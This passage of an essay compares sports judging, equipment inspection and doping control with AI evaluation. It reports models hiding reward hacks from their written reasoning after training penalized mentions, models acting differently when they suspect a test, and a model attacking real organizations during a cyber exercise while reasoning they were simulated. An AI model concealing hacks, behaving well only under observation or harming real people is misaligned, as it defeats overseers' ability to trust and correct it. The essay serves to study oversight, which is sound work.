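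AI work also varies in this respect. The quality of a birthday poem depends mostly on readers' opinion, so a panel can judge it much as skating judges mark composition. A diagnosis or a proof is more like the trial. Its rubric is only a best guess at what makes an answer right. Earlier experiments showed that raters accept convincing errors and that models learn to exploit rubrics.

In judged sports, the verdict of a properly run panel is final so that medals can be awarded. A developer cannot treat a panel's verdict as final when evaluating AI behavior that the evaluators cannot perform themselves. Independent marking and blinding are still worth using, but the developer also needs to compare some of the verdicts with a test or a later outcome.

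### Hiding a fault and removing it

Judges can see almost all of a gymnast's performance, so hiding a fault such as bent knees usually means correcting it. Deductions for visible faults therefore lead to better gymnastics.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, and can catch cheating that the actions alone would not reveal. But the text doesn't fully record how the model reached its answer. A model can take a shortcut without mentioning it, so a fault that disappears from the text can still be present in the work.

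Google saw this happen by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

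If the 26 percent increase reflects the number of hacks, every 100 at the start of training became 126 by the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Silent hacks roughly quadrupled. A supervisor who tracked only the hacking terms would have reported a large improvement while the problem grew.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, and suspicious features are not confirmed hacks. But in a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. That is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacks, though the increase in hacking may have had other causes.

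Deducting for every visible fault, as sports judges do, therefore fails for a model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa use the run to illustrate why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can still read the reasoning, as long as what they find does not affect the model's reward.

Reading it may become less useful anyway. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The institute found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than it had expected.

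### What the ski jumping judges could not see

Athletes conceal things too, but sports rely on separate inspectors, not judges, to check equipment and test for drugs. If inspection works, hidden reasoning might be a reason to add inspectors to AI evaluation rather than abandon the comparison. A scandal at the 2025 Nordic World Ski Championships in Trondheim, Norway, shows how well inspection works.

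A ski jumper's suit catches air and helps hold the jumper up, so the International Ski and Snowboard Federation (FIS) limits its cut and material. On March 7, 2025, the day before the men's large hill event, the Norwegian team's head coach, Magnus Brevig, his assistant, Thomas Lobben, and the suit technician, Adrian Livelten, altered the suits of Marius Lindvik and Johann André Forfang. According to the ruling by the FIS Ethics Committee (2026), the three put non-elastic thread into the crotch of each suit to improve the jumpers' performance. The suits had already passed inspection, Field Level Media reports.

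Style judges watch from beside the landing hill and mark how the jumper flies and lands. They cannot see a thread inside a seam, and the faults they look for, such as an unsteady flight or a poor landing, would not reveal it. If the thread did give a jumper more lift, he might have looked steadier.

Measuring the jump would not have exposed the thread either. Distance measurements had shown that Jan Boklöv's V style worked, but in Trondheim a jump could be measured accurately and still be illegal. Similarly, if an AI model has found the answer key to a benchmark, its score is correct but no longer reflects the ability the benchmark was built to measure.

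A secretly filmed video of the restitching exposed the scheme, the Associated Press reported. Officials could confirm the alteration only by tearing open the seams, according to a CNN report cited by Sport Resolutions. FIS disqualified both jumpers on the day of the event and voided their results. Four days later, it provisionally suspended them and the three staff members (FIS, 2025).

In August the jumpers accepted three-month bans and fines of 2,000 Swiss francs. FIS accused them of failing to question the adjustments, but not of knowing about the thread. Both had returned to World Cup competition by January 2026, when the committee banned each staff member for 18 months and ordered each to pay 5,000 francs in costs. The time the staff had already spent suspended counted toward their bans, so the bans ran only until about September 2026.

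The committee saw clear similarities between the offense and doping, for which the World Anti-Doping Code starts at a four-year ban if the athlete intended to cheat. It might have imposed a longer ban if FIS had not asked for 18 months. It also rejected the defense that nobody had shown the thread worked, because the three men admitted they intended it to work.

The federation's routine check missed the scheme because the staff acted after it, and the scheme was exposed mainly by anonymous video. A former FIS official told investigators that several countries had manipulated equipment in the 2023–24 season. The committee was prepared to assume that an unknown number of jumpers had escaped punishment over the years because inspectors either missed the violations or let them pass. Nobody can calculate what share of the cheating inspectors catch, because the violations they miss leave no record.

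Even so, imperfect inspection is better than asking style judges to guess what is inside a seam, and AI developers can organize inspection in a similar way. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before a model's release, monitoring while people use it, and investigation after an incident. The Norwegian suits would have passed the audit because they were altered afterward. A developer who changes a model after its audit, even slightly, should check it again.

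AI evaluation has no good equivalent yet of tearing open a suit's seam to inspect it. An official who does this knows what a legal seam looks like. Researchers can use interpretability tools to try to work out what a model's internal states represent, but they have no specification of what a safe model looks like inside. Hidden reasoning therefore calls for an added check, as hidden thread does, but that check is much less reliable.

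### When a model suspects a test

A gymnast who performs brilliantly in the Olympic final and badly for the rest of the year still deserves the gold medal, because the medal is for that performance. A safety test is only a sample of a model's behavior, so a refusal to help with an attack during the test is worth very little if the model helps with one the next day.

Doping control is the part of sport most like this. Many drugs help athletes train harder in the months before a competition, so a test on the day mainly catches careless athletes. Anti-doping agencies therefore also test without warning. Leading athletes must tell the agencies where they will be for one hour of every day, and the agencies can store samples for up to ten years and retest them with better methods.

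Surprise visits still miss a lot of doping. In 2018 Rolf Ulrich and colleagues published a survey of athletes at the 2011 athletics world championships, using a method designed to keep each person's answer private. They estimated that about 44 percent had doped in the past year, but only 0.5 percent of the drug tests at the championships were positive. The survey estimate may be too high if some athletes answered carelessly, but only a very large error could explain the gap.

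AI evaluators have more trouble surprising the system they are testing. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

The 96 percent figure does not show how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. If that rate were also 96 percent, the suspicion would not help the model tell tests from real use, so the model could not use it to behave well only during tests. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does.

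cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates a model's awareness of being tested from its tendency to behave the same way regardless. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 used interpretability tools to look for awareness that the model did not express. In 43 percent of transcripts, an AI judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

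The effect could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of cases when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of evaluations, evaluators will observe misbehavior in

0.96 × 0 + 0.04 × 10% = 0.4%

of them. If it suspects a test in only 10 percent of real tasks, it will misbehave in 9 percent of those, more than 20 times the rate in the evaluations. A larger number of similar tests would only measure the misleading 0.4 percent more precisely.

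A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. UK AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations.

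*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

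A model that suspects it is being tested may still misbehave. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Similarly, failing an announced drug test is much more informative than passing one. Developers can use tests of a model to find faults, but they should not treat a clean result as proof of safety.

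The closest thing to a surprise visit would be to review a random sample of the model's real work. Because the work is real, it cannot look artificial. The developer could also store records where the model cannot alter them, and examine them again when better tools exist. But a later review cannot undo an attack on a real company the way it can lead to a medal being reassigned. This is why UK AISI also describes using monitors to stop an agent before it causes harm.

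Punishment applies less well to AI than inspection does. The ethics committee wanted to deter other coaches, who have careers to lose. Developers who catch a model misbehaving usually train it further, and Google's run shows that training can remove the evidence while the behavior continues. Fines and bans may still deter the people who run AI companies.

### The best model may not be good enough

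Judged sports rank competitors against each other, so a contest produces a winner even if every competitor falls, and an error that raises every total equally does not change the ranking. In the Olympic halfpipe, only a rider's best run counts.

A decision about whether to release a model depends more on how bad its worst behavior is and how often it occurs than on how the model ranks against others. Suppose model A fails dangerously in one task out of 1,000 and model B in one out of 10,000. Raters who prefer B are right, but if people give B a million tasks a day, it will still fail dangerously about 100 times a day. And if the raters overlook the same kind of failure in both models, their comparison may be fair even if both models are unsafe.

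Establishing that failures are rare takes far more testing than choosing the better of two models. If a model fails with probability *p* on each test, independently of the others, the chance that it passes all *n* tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when

p ≈ 3 / n

A thousand tests without a failure can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3 percent. At a million tasks a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 failures. Ruling out rates above one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million tests without a failure. Both calculations assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in use.

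Comparisons between answers are still useful for training, where a better answer is progress even if it is not yet good enough. But they cannot justify a release on their own. Scores have the same limit if judges set them relative to the day's other performances, as in the halfpipe, or if they depend on how an average rater performs.

Sports apply absolute standards, but mostly outside the contest. The ISU requires skaters to reach a minimum technical score to enter its championships, and a judge who deviates too far from the expert's marks fails the licensing exam. A ski suit is legal or illegal regardless of what other teams wear. FIS can choose its limits because it writes the rules of the sport, but the limit for a dangerous AI failure depends on how much harm people will accept, which a panel's marks can't determine.

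Brevig told investigators that he had suspected other teams of experimenting with their suits too. His lawyers argued that FIS had let earlier violations go unpunished. FIS replied that "there is no right to equal treatment in injustice," and the committee found some merit in this. An AI company makes much the same argument as Brevig when it defends a risky model by pointing out that its competitors' models are no safer.
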